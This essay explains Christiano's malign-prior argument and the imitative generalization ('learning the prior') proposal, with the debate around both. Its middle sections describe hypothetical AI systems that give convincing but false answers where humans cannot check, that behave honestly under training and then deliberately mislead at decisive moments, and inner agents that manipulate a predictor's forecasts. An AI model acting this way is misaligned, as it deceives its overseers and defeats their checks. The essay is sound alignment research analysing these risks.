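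Steinhardt proposes judging an estimate by whether it predicts well in many situations, including ones that interventions would create. For example, a shop could offer only cold drinks on a cool day and see how many people leave without buying. The model that infers indifference predicts that few will, so the result would expose its mistake. Steinhardt acknowledges that it is unclear how to train a system to do well in situations that never occurred, since there are no data from them.

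## Why might a neural network's implicit prior be a safety problem?

In 2020, Christiano argued that a neural network's implicit prior is a safety problem. Engineers accept whatever inductive bias a network has, and he thinks that bias may favour programs that give good answers only where people can check them. His argument has four premises:

1. Fitting a network to data relies on a prior that nobody endorses.
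2. With limited data, the breadth of that prior guarantees little.
3. A broad prior contains programs that act as priors themselves, and some of them are better than the prior that contains them.
4. The simplest of these better priors may be agents that pursue goals.

A poor prior makes neural networks need more data and extrapolate in ways people wouldn't endorse, but this alone does not imply danger. If everyone builds AI from neural networks, the handicap applies equally to systems that do what people want and systems that don't. Christiano thinks the handicap matters for safety because it is worse for some questions than for others, and some agents never need to answer those harder questions.

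### Priors inside other priors

A prior can include hypotheses about how plausible other hypotheses are. Suppose half the coins in a series are fair and half are biased, with a 0.9 chance of heads. A learner tosses each coin five times. It starts out almost certain that only 1% of the coins are biased, and assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to half of them being biased. Each coin's tosses provide, on average, about 0.5 nats of evidence for the 50% hypothesis over the 1% hypothesis. After 50 coins, the learner's forecasts will usually be based almost entirely on the prior that half the coins are biased, despite its low initial probability.

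Hierarchical Bayes is designed to learn a prior from data. A universal prior does this automatically, because the programs it covers include ones that average over hypotheses. Christiano therefore distinguishes two ways a belief can appear in a universal prior. A direct specification is a program that computes the belief's forecasts. An indirect specification is a program that first sets up a better prior, under which the belief is more probable.

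His example is a programming language in which programmers must repeat every character ten times. A program that takes $n$ characters in an ordinary language takes $10n$ when written directly in this one. A programmer can instead write an interpreter for the ordinary language, which takes $10k$ characters if it is $k$ characters long before repetition, and then add the program in its normal form, for a total of $10k + n$. With $k = 1{,}000$ and $n = 5{,}000$, the direct version takes 50,000 characters and the indirect version takes 15,000. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so the indirect version has overwhelmingly more weight.

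*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) describes a variant of Python in which letters count only if they appear ten times in a row, except inside quotation marks. Python has a command that runs quoted text as code, so the shortest version of almost any program in the variant is that command followed by ordinary Python in quotation marks. If the variant had a security feature that Python lacks, the shortest programs would all bypass it.

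Christiano thinks changing the programming language does not fully solve the problem, because "draw a random program" is a poor prior in any language. An intelligent agent that knew nothing about its particular world could still work out a better prior. For instance, it could consider only worlds that contain an agent reasoning this way and in which that agent's choices matter. This would rule out most programs and raise the probability of the rest.

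Suppose describing such an agent takes $a$ bits, and fitting the data takes $d$ bits under the outer prior and $d'$ under the agent's prior. The indirect route has more weight when

$$a + d' < d.$$

If describing the agent takes 10,000 bits and its better prior saves 30,000, the indirect route has $2^{20{,}000}$ times the weight of the direct one. Nobody has measured either number for a realistic case. One objection, in the comments on Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), is that a general predictor that runs the right program is almost never the shortest way to write that program. The reply is that a moderately complex world can easily take longer to describe than a predictor that learns about it.

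Universality does not prevent any of this, because its bound is too loose to help a learner with limited data. Christiano says that any two universal priors reach the same conclusions given enough data, but Sterkenburg points out that for any two Solomonoff predictors, there are some sequences on which their forecasts never converge.

### Questions that nobody can check

Christiano's first concern is that a model that predicts well on questions people can check may not do so on questions they can't. He calls a fact accessible if people can check it, or if the simplest model that gets the checkable facts right also gets this one right. For example, a model that forecasts tomorrow by simulating the physics exactly might also forecast next year. Other facts are inaccessible. People can check a forecast of what Alice will say but not a claim about what she is thinking, and a bank statement may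 not show how much money they really control.

A model may need a detailed representation of Alice's thoughts to predict her words. Suppose engineers train it further to answer questions about those thoughts, rewarding correct answers where they can check and plausible, consistent ones where they can't. At least two policies would do well:

- The intended policy translates the model's representation of Alice's mind into words.
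- The instrumental policy, as Christiano calls it, gives whichever answer will score best with the people doing the training.

On questions that people can check reliably, the intended and instrumental policies both give the true answer. On other questions, the instrumental policy gives the most convincing answer, whether or not it is true. If the two policies score equally well on the training data, the choice between them depends on the prior. Christiano suspects that the instrumental policy is simpler. A capable model already has the knowledge needed to predict what people will approve of, but the intended policy needs extra machinery to put the model's representation into words. If this machinery adds 100 bits, a prior based on description length favours the instrumental policy by a factor of $2^{100}$. If people sometimes mistake a true answer for a false one, the data also favour the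 instrumental policy.

There are two reasons to doubt that training would produce an instrumental policy, which gives whatever answers it predicts will score best. First, a weak model may not understand its training well enough to predict those answers, although Christiano thinks it unsafe to rely on this as models become more capable. Second, the policy wastes computation by working out what is true before deciding what to say, and training could penalize that waste. But a preference for simple models seems to be important for learning, and Christiano doubts that engineers could replace it with a preference for models that use little computation and still compete.

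He says inaccessible facts become dangerous when people care about them, knowing them confers an advantage, and some AI systems can use that knowledge for ambitious goals of their own. To illustrate the advantage, he imagines a company that makes every decision by testing its effect on easily measured quantities. Its code would become impossible to maintain, and it would lose its customers' goodwill and run into trouble with regulators, so a rival that took those things into account would beat it.

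An AI system could use everything it knows to pursue a goal that is easy to measure, such as total reward over the next 50 years. People who want to know whether a plan will lead to human flourishing need an answer to that particular question, which may be inaccessible, whereas a single accessible long-term goal is enough to make an AI system dangerous. Christiano calls the argument informal and sees a reasonable chance that someone will find a loophole in it.

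### Good predictions as a means to an end

Christiano's second concern is a program that predicts well for its own purposes. Many goals would give an agent a reason to forecast accurately while people are checking, since training would otherwise change or replace it. That reason disappears on questions nobody can check, where the agent may knowingly give a false answer that serves its goal.

We can't detect this agent from its past forecasts if it has behaved exactly like an honest predictor. A low total log loss doesn't rule it out either. In the bridge example, the timing of the one damaging error was accidental, but an agent could choose to make a false forecast when it would most advance its goal.

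*Notes on Learning the Prior* relates these concerns to the standard distinction between outer and inner alignment. Uncheckable questions are mainly a problem of outer alignment, the task of writing a training objective that expresses what people want. An agent with its own purposes is a problem of inner alignment, which concerns whether the trained system pursues that objective. *Notes on Learning the Prior* adds that both arguments rely on an informal notion of simplicity bias in networks.

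### The stronger claim about Solomonoff induction

Christiano makes a stronger claim about Solomonoff induction, whose universal prior gives shorter programs more weight. He thinks agents with better priors would come to dominate its forecasts. Xu explains the reasoning with the task of predicting what a person will type next. A program could simulate the person's surroundings, the Earth, or the whole universe from its beginning. The prior does not penalize long running times, and the early universe is simpler to describe than the Earth, so the shortest program may be one that simulates the whole universe. But the program must also specify where in the universe to find the typing, which could take many bits.

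Another program could simulate a different universe whose inhabitants have a reason to simulate ours. If they find that their physics is simple, they can infer that a short program describes it, and that events in their universe therefore affect the forecasts of anyone who uses Solomonoff induction. They could put accurate forecasts wherever a short program would be likely to read them. When someone in another universe relied on those forecasts for an important decision, the inhabitants could change one to suit themselves.

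Xu estimates how long such a program would be, using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. He allows about 4 bytes for the rules, 8 for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and 2 for an instruction to read the output. Allowing for error, he gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. Identifying an important decision in our world would take at least a million bytes, so the program for a universe of agents would add little to the total. The starting pattern is the weakest part of the estimate, since nobody has shown that a pattern that small can lead to intelligent life.

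The agents can also choose which cases to predict well. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that favours them, and that one decision in a thousand is important. By ignoring all other cases, the agents could give these $10^9$ to $10^{12}$ times as much probability, a gain of 30 to 40 bits. Participants in the debate call this the anthropic update.

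Wyeth had rejected the argument but partly changed his mind. Solomonoff induction does not assume that the predictor is a physical device inside the world. Under its prior, the observations could equally well come from inside a star. A direct program therefore needs extra bits to specify that they come from a robot's sensors or a person's eyes. A program containing agents who care only about influencing decision-makers needs few of these extra bits, because the agents' goal already implies most of that information.

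### Objections and replies

A program that makes a million good forecasts and then a deliberately false one seems to need extra instructions, which would reduce its weight in the prior. Xu replies that the program needs to specify only a simple universe, because the agents who evolve there can decide to give the false forecast. A second objection is that groups of agents with different aims might cancel out one another's influence. Xu answers that weight falls exponentially with complexity, so one simple group could dominate any particular version of the prior.

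It is less clear how the agents would know where to put their forecasts. A critic commenting on *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* points out that the agents can study their own physics but not the rule that turns it into output. In the critic's example, a program has 80 output instructions with three possible settings each, so the agents would face $3^{80}$ equally likely rules, or about 127 bits of uncertainty. Greater intelligence would not help them guess the right one.

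Christiano replies that the direct program also needs an unlikely output rule, because it has to read from a particular camera on Earth. The agents can write the same message in many places, for example in high-energy experiments and in the arrangement of star-sized clumps of matter. He is confident that rules whose output they can influence are far more common than rules that read from one camera. He admits that the camera has an advantage because it comes earlier in history, when there are fewer interesting things for a rule to pick out.

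The critic also objects that Christiano's agents make too many choices at random. Christiano had said the agents could use fewer resources by making the attempt with a probability of only 1%, which would lose about 7 bits. The critic replies that such losses add up, and that a short program could make the anthropic update directly, without agents. One participant estimated about 96 bits for the route through agents and about 30 for the direct route, but the ranges around those guesses were wide enough to reverse the order. If the direct route really is shorter, the outer prior already contains a harmless program with the same advantage, so the agents lose their advantage.

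*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), by the blogger nostalgebraist, raises the problem that no program can compute the universal prior. Agents inside a program therefore can't simulate anyone who uses it exactly. They could study a computable approximation, but nobody has shown that what they learned would let them influence the universal prior itself. Simulation also takes time, so if the agents simulate a world in which someone runs their universe, the simulated copy of their universe lags behind the original. By the time the copy reaches the output they want to change, the agents may already have passed that point.

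A reply compares the agents to one of ten experts advising a government. The expert can guess how officials will decide whom to trust without simulating the whole government. This answers the objection about simulation fairly well, since agents can reason about things they can't fully simulate, and nostalgebraist accepts that they might find such shortcuts. But the comparison doesn't show that they could predict a distant decision precisely enough to benefit from it.

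Xu discusses another possible remedy, a "speed prior", which adds a penalty that grows with the logarithm of a program's running time. This would count against programs that must simulate the evolution of life before they forecast anything. But he cites an argument by Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, that a fast program can still contain slower ones. For example, the quickest way to solve a classification problem may be to search for a neural network and then use it, and that search need not favor the fastest one.

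A commenter on Wyeth's post suggests considering only programs up to a fixed length and running time. The resulting predictor is computable, and its total error relative to the best program within those limits is still bounded. The reply is that this bound doesn't control when the errors occur, so an agent inside the predictor could wait for the right moment to cause one.

Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument, but concludes that it relies on strong assumptions about the agents. Their universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly quickly and have enough computing power for many simulations. The agents must also care about influencing other universes. Their hypothesis loses weight each time an expected intervention fails to happen. He guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign "in practice". That seems a fair reading of the debate, because the conclusion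 depends on differences of perhaps tens of bits between programs that nobody can write down.

### Which premises apply to trained networks?

The first premise applies, since nobody chooses a network's prior over functions because they believe it. The second applies more strongly than in the ideal case, because a real network is computable and so lacks the weak guarantee that universality provides.

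There is also good evidence that training can produce one prior inside another. A prior-data fitted network starts with one implicit prior and learns to forecast with another, which its designers built into the training tasks. This is an indirect specification in Christiano's sense. But the designers wanted a network that learns from its input, so the result does not show how often an inner learner arises when nobody intends it. The experiments also did not test whether such a learner had goals.

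The evidence on simplicity is more limited. Mingard and colleagues measured a strong preference for simple functions, but only in a toy class of functions, and Wilson describes the preference as mild. Sterkenburg (2026) notes that several recent papers use Solomonoff induction to help explain deep learning, but he calls it only "a potential piece in the puzzle". None of this shows that the instrumental policy is simpler than the intended one in the sense that matters for a large network. Which policy has the shorter description also depends on the "language", which here is the network's architecture and training procedure.

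The scenario of agents in other universes does not apply directly to neural networks. Solomonoff induction can run a short program for an unlimited time, whereas a network does limited computation for each forecast and can't simulate a universe until life evolves. Training also adjusts one set of weights step by step instead of averaging over every program, so it might never reach a simple agent even if some setting of the weights would produce one.

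A review published with Xu's post argues, informally and without a proof, that the problem is more general. On this view, it could arise in any AI system that prefers simple explanations, judges hypotheses by how well they explain its own observations, and can reason about which simple worlds would contain someone simulating it. Such a system could act on what it thinks its simulators want, even if no other universe actually influenced it. David Matolcsi's *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) similarly holds that Solomonoff induction is not essential to the argument.

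One commenter on nostalgebraist's post thinks the problem is irrelevant to real AI, because a system descended from a language model could recognise malign hypotheses and dismiss them, as people do. A participant in the discussion of Wyeth's post questions this kind of answer, because the system has to use its beliefs about the world to decide what to dismiss, and a malign hypothesis is part of those beliefs.

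The fourth premise therefore remains a conjecture. An inner predictor that beats the outer prior might be an agent, but it might also be a fixed procedure with no aims, like the networks trained to forecast coin tosses. Christiano says it is unclear how serious either of his concerns is in practice.

### A prior that inner programs can't beat

Christiano nevertheless concludes that engineers should give the outer system a better prior instead of trying to contain the effects of a bad one. He wants that prior to be competitive, meaning that no program inside the system can predictably outperform it, as judged by the prior that people would endorse on reflection. Some inner program will always fit a particular set of data better by chance, which doesn't count as predictable. But in the case of the conjuror's coins, anyone who knows about conjurors could have said in advance that a 1% prior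 on a coin being biased would do worse than a higher one.

The standard allows for limited computing power. No real network can use an ideal prior, but if training has found an inner program with a better prior than the network's, the network could have used a better one. A reply to nostalgebraist similarly argues that an induction method that made the best possible use of its computing power could not contain a better predictor. The methods people build are rarely that efficient.

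Christiano calls finding the right prior "plan A" because he thinks a system with an inferior prior is inherently unstable. Engineers can try to stop a better inner predictor from taking over, but training will keep rewarding changes that let it do so. Since nobody can write the right prior down, he proposes learning it from people's judgments.

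## How does Christiano's proposal learn a human prior?

In *Learning the prior* (2020), Christiano proposes that people decide how lessons from the available data carry over to new kinds of question. Neural networks would still make most of the judgments, but only by imitating human judgments on the kinds of question the networks were trained on. Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano at OpenAI, describes a simpler version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021).

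### From a person's forecasts to a text

Let $D$ be the labelled data, a set of questions $x$ with known answers $y$, and let $D^*$ be a set of unanswered questions of a different kind. In Christiano's example, $D$ contains forecasts from the last few years and $D^*$ contains questions about the coming years that matter for planning. The usual method fits a network to $D$ and applies it to $D^*$, so the new answers depend on the network's inductive bias, such as a preference for small weights.

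If $D$ and $D^*$ are both small, a person can read $D$, learn from it and predict the answers to $D^*$, using their own sense of what is plausible.

Suppose $D^*$ has a million questions, while $D$ is still short enough to read. The person answers a random sample of $D^*$, perhaps 10,000 questions, and a network learns to predict those answers and answers the rest. A commenter asked whether this only reintroduces the network's strange prior one step later. Christiano replied that networks do well when engineers can draw as many training questions as they like from $D^*$, because the training and test questions are then IID. The network's inductive bias still has some effect, since two networks with different architectures would disagree on some questions, but it is the person who generalizes from $D$ to $D^*$.

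The difficult case is when $D$ has billions of examples and the person has time to read only a few pages. Christiano's solution is a text, $Z$, that the person takes as given when answering. It might contain some forecasting methods, a few background assumptions and estimates of many quantities. The task is then to find a $Z$ that would lead the person to forecast roughly as they would after studying all of $D$.

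### The objective

Christiano chooses the text that maximizes

$$\log \mathrm{Prior}(Z) + \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log f(y \mid x, Z).$$

$\mathrm{Prior}(Z)$ is the probability that a person gives to $Z$ before seeing $D$. The network $f$ estimates the probability $f(y \mid x, Z)$ that a person would give to the answer $y$ if they assumed that everything in $Z$ was true. The sum is therefore high when people who rely on $Z$ give high probabilities to the correct answers.

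*Notes on Learning the Prior* derives this objective from Bayes' rule. The posterior probability of $Z$ is proportional to $P(D \mid Z)\,P(Z)$. If the examples are independent given $Z$, the logarithm of that product is the sum above. People supply the prior and the likelihood, considering no more than one example at a time, and computers combine those judgments over billions of examples, which people don't have time to do.

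Suppose $D$ records whether past building projects finished on time. Text A states that most large projects run late, and text B that builders usually meet their planned dates. People who haven't seen the records find B ten times as plausible, so B starts with a lead of $\ln 10$, or about 2.3 nats. But people who assume A give the actual outcomes a typical probability of 0.60, against 0.55 for people who assume B. Each project therefore favours A by $\ln(0.60/0.55)$, or about 0.087 nats. B still has the higher total after ten projects, but A overtakes it at the 27th and leads by about 85 nats after 1,000.

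### The training procedure

In Barnes's version, engineers train three networks with people's help:

1. People judge how plausible various candidate texts are, and the first network learns to predict $\log \mathrm{Prior}(Z)$.
2. People see questions from $D$ together with a candidate text and judge how likely each answer is if the text is true. The second network, $f$, learns to predict these judgments.
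3. A search looks for the text with the highest total score.
4. As the search reaches new texts, people judge some of those too, and engineers retrain both networks.
5. Once the search has settled on a text $Z^*$, people use it to answer a random sample of questions from $D^*$.
6. The third network learns to predict those answers, and then answers the rest of $D^*$.

Few people could say how probable a page of text is, so Barnes would ask them to compare two texts. Comparisons are enough because the search depends only on which text scores higher. If people find one text 1,000 times as plausible as another, the first term of its score is higher by $\ln 1{,}000$, or 6.9 nats, whatever the absolute probabilities are.

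The retraining in step 4 keeps the networks accurate on the texts the search is currently considering. A network trained only on early, crude texts could be badly wrong about later ones, and a search through millions of candidates would tend to pick the texts that the network scored too highly by the widest margin. Christiano points out that $f$ only has to be accurate for texts close to the current $Z$, which may make it much easier to train.

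Engineers also must not train a network on $D$ and then use it on $D^*$, since that would bring back the extrapolation they wanted to avoid. Barnes's third network learns from people's answers to $D^*$ itself. Christiano's original version trains a single $f$ on questions from both sets. In either version, people can check any final answer by answering the same question themselves using $Z^*$.

Searching for a text is hard because words can't be adjusted gradually, as a network's weights can. Engineers train a network by calculating how a tiny change to each weight would affect the score, then adjusting all the weights slightly in the direction that improves it. Christiano suggests that people could write candidate texts or edit the current one, and that a network could learn to guide the search by imitating them. He also admits that finding $Z$ might be much harder than fitting a network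 to $D$, which would give engineers a strong reason to skip the procedure.

### Huskies on snow

Barnes illustrates the scheme with photographs of dogs. In $D$, every husky stands on snow, while some of the huskies in $D^*$ stand on grass. The people labelling the photographs know what dogs are but not what the breeds look like, and they have no guidebook. $Z$ is the guidebook that the search has to write. It could describe huskies in either of two ways:

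- A husky is a big, fluffy dog that resembles a wolf.
- A picture with a lot of white in its lower half shows a husky.

If no other breed in $D$ stands on snow, the two rules fit the data equally well. If people using either rule give the correct label a probability of 0.95 on every photograph, the two sums over $D$ are equal however many photographs there are, so the prior decides between the rules. People who have never heard of huskies still expect a breed's name to refer to the animal rather than the background. If they find the first rule 1,000 times as plausible, its total is 6.9 nats higher. They will then use it to label huskies on grass correctly, and the final network will learn from those labels. A network fitted directly to $D$ might have learned the snow rule, because that rule fits the photographs just as well and the network's inductive bias need not favour rules about dogs.

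The human prior can't make up for a much worse fit to the data. If $D$ also contained four huskies with clipped coats, still on snow, people using the first rule might give the correct label a probability of only 0.1 for each. Each photograph would then favour the snow rule by $\ln(0.95/0.1)$, or about 2.25 nats, and together the four would outweigh the first rule's advantage of 6.9 nats. A third rule, which described wolf-like dogs with long or clipped coats, could beat both if the search found it.

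Barnes acknowledges that the example is artificial, since guides to dog breeds already exist and people could study $D$ and take their own notes. The scheme is worth using only when the patterns in the data are too complicated for people to find without help. It also needs networks that can imitate people's judgments well, because otherwise the answers to $D^*$ would reflect the networks' limits as well as people's beliefs.

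### Why the knowledge stays in Z

Since $f$ would normally have far more parameters than a short text has words, it could store a lot of information about $D$. Charlie Steiner, a commenter on Christiano's post, asked what would keep that information in $Z$. Christiano answered that engineers train $f$ only to predict what a person would say, given $x$ and $Z$, and never to get the answers in $D$ right.

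Suppose $Z$ is a bad guidebook that describes huskies as small and hairless. Shown a photograph of a husky, a person who accepted the guidebook would give the label "husky" a low probability, perhaps 0.02. The best possible $f$ therefore also gives 0.02, and an $f$ that used a memorized correct label would do worse. The search uses the correct labels only to compare texts, and at that point it can change $Z$ but not what $f$ learns to imitate. A fact about $D$ can therefore improve the score only if it is in $Z$, where people can judge whether it is plausible.

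If engineers instead adjusted $f$ to raise the total score, $f$ could learn the snow rule from the photographs and ignore $Z$. The search might then return a sensible description of huskies that had no effect on the answers. Asking an ordinary model to explain its forecasts has the same weakness, because the explanation need not match the calculation that produced them. In Christiano's scheme, people make the forecasts using the text, so a text that sounds sensible but doesn't help them gets a poor score.

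Christiano compares the arrangement to a universal prior in which the person serves as the programming language, $Z$ is the program, and $f$ is a fast approximation to running it. The search should therefore favour explanations in terms of concepts that people use.

### One hypothesis or a distribution?

Christiano intends $Z$ to describe a distribution over hypotheses. He gives the example of an epidemic's R0, the average number of people each infected person infects early in the outbreak. $Z$ could describe R0 as uniformly distributed between 2 and 3. A single best guess of 2.5 implies about 98 new cases in the fifth round of infection after one initial case. Values from 2 to 3 imply anything from 32 to 243, so a planner who saw only the best guess would be far too confident.

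In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about risks from AI, Barnes also says that the scheme isn't meant to produce a single most probable hypothesis, which statisticians call a maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. *Notes on Learning the Prior* finds the sources ambiguous on this point. Christiano also describes the result as the set of assumptions and estimates that works best on past data, and maximizing a log prior plus a log likelihood gives a MAP estimate. The notes therefore treat $Z^*$ as a MAP estimate.

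The two readings are compatible if each candidate $Z$ is itself a distribution, and the search looks for the best one. The first term of the objective then has to change. Christiano says that what he calls $\mathrm{Prior}(Z)$ is really a KL divergence between $Z$ and the prior. Let $\pi(h)$ be the probability that a person gives to hypothesis $h$ before seeing the data, and let $Z(h)$ be the probability that $Z$ gives it. The search could then maximize

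$$J(Z) = \sum_h Z(h)\,\log P(D \mid h) - \mathrm{KL}(Z\,\|\,\pi).$$

The first part favours distributions that put their weight on hypotheses that fit the data, and the second penalizes moving away from the prior. Using Bayes' rule to replace $P(D \mid h)\,\pi(h)$ with $P(D)\,P(h \mid D)$ gives

$$J(Z) = \log P(D) - \mathrm{KL}\bigl(Z\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid D)\bigr).$$

Since $P(D)$ doesn't depend on $Z$, the maximum occurs when the remaining KL divergence is zero, which happens only when $Z$ is the Bayesian posterior. This is why Barnes says that, with a KL divergence in place of the prior, the scheme gives exactly the same result as a Bayesian update on all of $D$.

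"Exactly" is a little too strong, because the formula for $J$ takes the logarithm of each hypothesis's probability and then averages. A person who reads $Z$ and makes one forecast per question averages the probabilities first, and the score takes the logarithm afterwards. Christiano seems to have this second procedure in mind, because he says the forecasts will reflect the uncertainty in $Z$. In the earlier example with even prior odds on a fair and a biased coin, the probability of the biased coin after five heads is 95% under $J$, as under Bayes' rule, but about 91% under the second procedure.

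The difference is much larger when no hypothesis is true. For the 0.7 coin, with only 0.5 and 0.9 allowed, $J$ settles on 0.5, as Bayes' rule does, while the best $Z$ under the second procedure keeps the mixture that forecasts 0.7. The second forecast is better, but the difference means that what the scheme learns depends partly on people's instructions for using $Z$.

### What form could Z take?

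A few pages of text would be easiest for people to use, but would limit the quality of the answers. Christiano says that forecasts made from such a text wouldn't even match those of someone who had spent years practising on $D$. He wants the scheme to answer questions like those in $D$ at least as accurately as a network fitted directly to the data.

Longer texts might also take too long to read to be practical, and some knowledge is hard to put into words. Barnes thinks it is probably easier to teach someone about a breed with examples than with a written description, so a guidebook might need diagrams. Diagrams help because human vision is so good, but it is much less clear how to help a person follow instructions about how proteins fold.

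Amplification and debate could let people use a text they can't read in full. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into parts and gives them to model assistants. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. $Z$ could be a library of books about the world. To answer a question, two models would debate what to predict if everything in the library were true, and each would quote the few passages that supported its case. *Notes on Learning the Prior* compares this to spending a few hours on Wikipedia before giving each answer. Judging how plausible the whole library is would be much harder than looking things up in it. Like $f$, the assistants would have to learn from people's judgments, not from the correct answers in $D$.

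The assistants could also consult $D$ directly, without $Z$, but this would be very slow. In the AXRP interview, Barnes imagines two models debating how to solve a physics problem. One has found over many earlier problems that arguments from the conservation of energy tend to work better than adding up the forces. It has no further argument for this, and its opponent claims the opposite. To settle the dispute, the judge would need to go through the earlier problems, and again whenever a similar dispute came up. Imitative generalization goes through the data once and records the lesson in $Z$, which the models can quote in later debates.

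A library might be too large to write down, so Christiano considers having a network, $M_Z$, generate whichever part someone asks for, such as the $i$th word of a text trillions of words long. He doubts that one continuous text would work, and prefers a tree in which the network explains each complex item in terms of slightly simpler ones, until the pieces are short enough to read. If each item led to ten simpler ones, six steps would reach any of a million pieces.

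Generating the library could also avoid the problem of searching through texts. Engineers would train $M_Z$ to imitate how people, helped by amplification, propose candidate libraries. A short list of numbers, $z$, would determine which library it produced. The search could then adjust these numbers gradually, as training adjusts a network's weights, and $f$ would read the numbers instead of the library. Christiano calls training such a generator an open problem in machine learning.

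Barnes suggests that $Z$ could also be a neural network with written notes on what its parts do, such as "neuron 327 responds to dogs' ears." The search would adjust the weights and the notes together. People would judge whether the combination was plausible, and would assume the notes were true when they used the network to label photographs.

The notes are much shorter than an equivalent text because they don't have to explain everything. Barnes imagines a blind person labelling the photographs. This person would have to calculate the edges of every shape from individual pixel values if they had only written instructions. With an annotated network, they could check whether the detectors for floppy ears, tails and fluffy coats had responded, without knowing how those detectors worked. Engineers could also begin the search from a network already fitted to $D$, which would contain many useful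 detectors.

False notes would lower the score in one of two ways. If a note describes a boat detector as a detector of pointy ears, people who rely on it will mislabel dogs, and their labels will fit $D$ less well. If a note describes a snow detector as a husky detector, people will still label all the photographs in $D$ correctly, so the mistake can lower the score only through the prior. Someone who sees that the supposed husky detector gets no input from the detectors for ears, tails or coats should find the note implausible. Barnes says it remains unclear what notes would let people understand a large network well enough to use all the knowledge it contains, or to judge whether the network is plausible.

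### Towards the network's own weights

People could also get an excellent score on $D$ by following a $Z$ that is just an instruction to copy the output of a large network fitted to the same data. Their answers to $D^*$ would then be the network's, and so would depend on its prior instead of the human one. In the interview, Barnes says people need to give this shortcut a low prior, so that a $Z$ that sets out what the network has learned can beat it. She thinks this may be possible but is confused about how to represent knowledge in a way that allows it.

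This requirement is demanding because $D$ is large. If the explained version did just 0.001 nats worse per example, it would be a million nats behind over a billion examples. People would have to consider the shortcut less plausible by a factor of $e^{1{,}000{,}000}$ to make up the difference. An explanation that leaves out even a little of what the network has learned is therefore likely to score worse than the shortcut, unless people rule the shortcut out altogether.

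In 2020, Christiano imagined a $Z$ much larger than a neural network and stored in compressed form by another network. About a year later, according to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, he wrote in a comment that he had moved away from this idea and now thought $Z$ would have to reflect the structure of the network that engineers would otherwise fit directly to $D$. That network's weights already hold what it learned from $D$ in compressed form, so a $Z$ of about the same size should be enough to compete with it. But he found it hard to see how $Z$ could compete without looking a lot like those weights.

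This makes the size of $Z$ more manageable, but $Z$ is then much harder for people to read than a book. Christiano called the task "really hard" and suspected it might only restate the original problem. He decided to start with the case where people have time to examine every part of a network-sized $Z$, and to deal with limits on their time later. Geoffrey Irving, quoted in the notes, expressed a similar opinion in 2022, writing that "Z-is-weights is a likely endpoint".

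### The comparison with Microscope AI

If $Z$ is an annotated network, the scheme resembles Chris Olah's idea of Microscope AI. In Barnes's summary, researchers train a network, examine what it has learned and use that knowledge to help people with their work, but never use the network itself. She thinks this is safer because nobody has to deploy anything that resembles an agent, and because people can inspect each piece of knowledge before using it, so they won't unknowingly rely on a concept that generalizes badly.

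Both proposals require a version of the network's knowledge that people can understand, and nobody knows whether one exists for every network. Microscope AI tries to extract it after training, while imitative generalization searches for it directly. The search also tests the notes by checking whether people who rely on them give the right answers on $D$. But imitative generalization keeps only some of the safety benefits of Microscope AI. People who label photographs with an annotated network are running that network, so the parts they don't understand still affect their answers. The final model is also a network, trained to imitate those people.

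Barnes gives the OpenAI Microscope, a collection of images showing what the neurons in several vision networks respond to, as an example of what $Z$ might contain. The team behind it learned a lot about identifying dog breeds by exploring it. This suggests that people can learn something useful by inspecting a network, although Barnes says it is hard to tell whether they could recover everything the network has learned. Vision is also a favourable case, since people can look at a picture of what a neuron detects.

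*Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests that if $Z$ has to resemble the network's weights, imitative generalization may become a version of Microscope AI. The two would still differ in how they choose and test an explanation, but both would need people to understand a large network in great detail. In the interview, Barnes says she and her colleagues had no version in mind that seemed likely to work, though she thought the direction was right.

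## Can people judge how probable a very large body of claims is?

The first term of Christiano's objective, $\mathrm{Prior}(Z)$, is a single probability for all of $Z$. If $Z$ is a library, a person judging that probability would have to consider every passage, but people can weigh only a few claims at once. Geoffrey Irving, then a safety researcher at DeepMind, wrote notes on this difficulty in January 2021. Evan Hubinger published them in 2022 as *Learning the smooth prior*, with a discussion between Irving and Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher.

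The most direct reading of $\mathrm{Prior}(Z)$ is the probability that every claim in $Z$ is true. If the claims are $z_1, \dots, z_K$, then

$$P(Z) = P(z_1 \text{ and } z_2 \text{ and } \dots \text{ and } z_K).$$

A single claim that is certainly false makes this zero, however good the rest of $Z$ is.

### Why dependence matters

If a thousand independent claims each have a probability of 0.999, the probability that they are all true is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 0.37. For ten thousand such claims, it is about 0.00005. Any long reference work probably contains a mistake, so a low $P(Z)$ is not evidence that a text is bad. The search only requires judging which of two texts is more probable, but that judgment also depends on how the claims are related.

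Irving's example starts with four ways of saying that huskies are large, fluffy dogs that resemble wolves. If each sentence has a probability of 0.9, the probability that all four are true is also about 0.9, because anything that made one false would almost certainly make the others false. Adding the unrelated claim that tomatoes are usually red, also at 0.9, lowers the joint probability to about 0.81. Someone who wrongly treated all five as independent would get about 0.59.

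Errors of this kind could change which text the search picks. In the husky example, the human prior gave the correct rule a lead of 6.9 nats over the snow rule. Suppose the guidebook with the correct rule also contained 66 paraphrases of it, each with a probability of 0.9. A judge who counted these as independent claims would subtract about 0.105 nats for each, and the lead would disappear.

Barnes's method of asking people to compare two texts helps only a little. If the texts differ in one sentence, $a$ in the first and $b$ in the second, and share the remainder $R$, then

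$$\frac{P(a \text{ and } R)}{P(b \text{ and } R)} = \frac{P(a \mid R)}{P(b \mid R)}.$$

People no longer have to say how probable $R$ is, but they still have to judge $a$ and $b$ assuming that everything in $R$ is true, and $R$ may contain a library's worth of claims.

### Claims that shade into one another

Irving's interpolation argument is that claims don't fall into independent groups with paraphrases in the same group. If they did, people could judge one group at a time and multiply the results. He assumes that a network generates the claims in $Z$. Such networks often represent each sentence as a point in a continuous space, so we can move in small steps from the husky sentence to the tomato sentence and have the network write out a sentence at every step. Each sentence means nearly the same as the one before it, yet the first and last are unrelated. Smaller steps would produce more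 sentences that mean nearly the same as any given claim, so we can't assume that a claim depends on only a few others.

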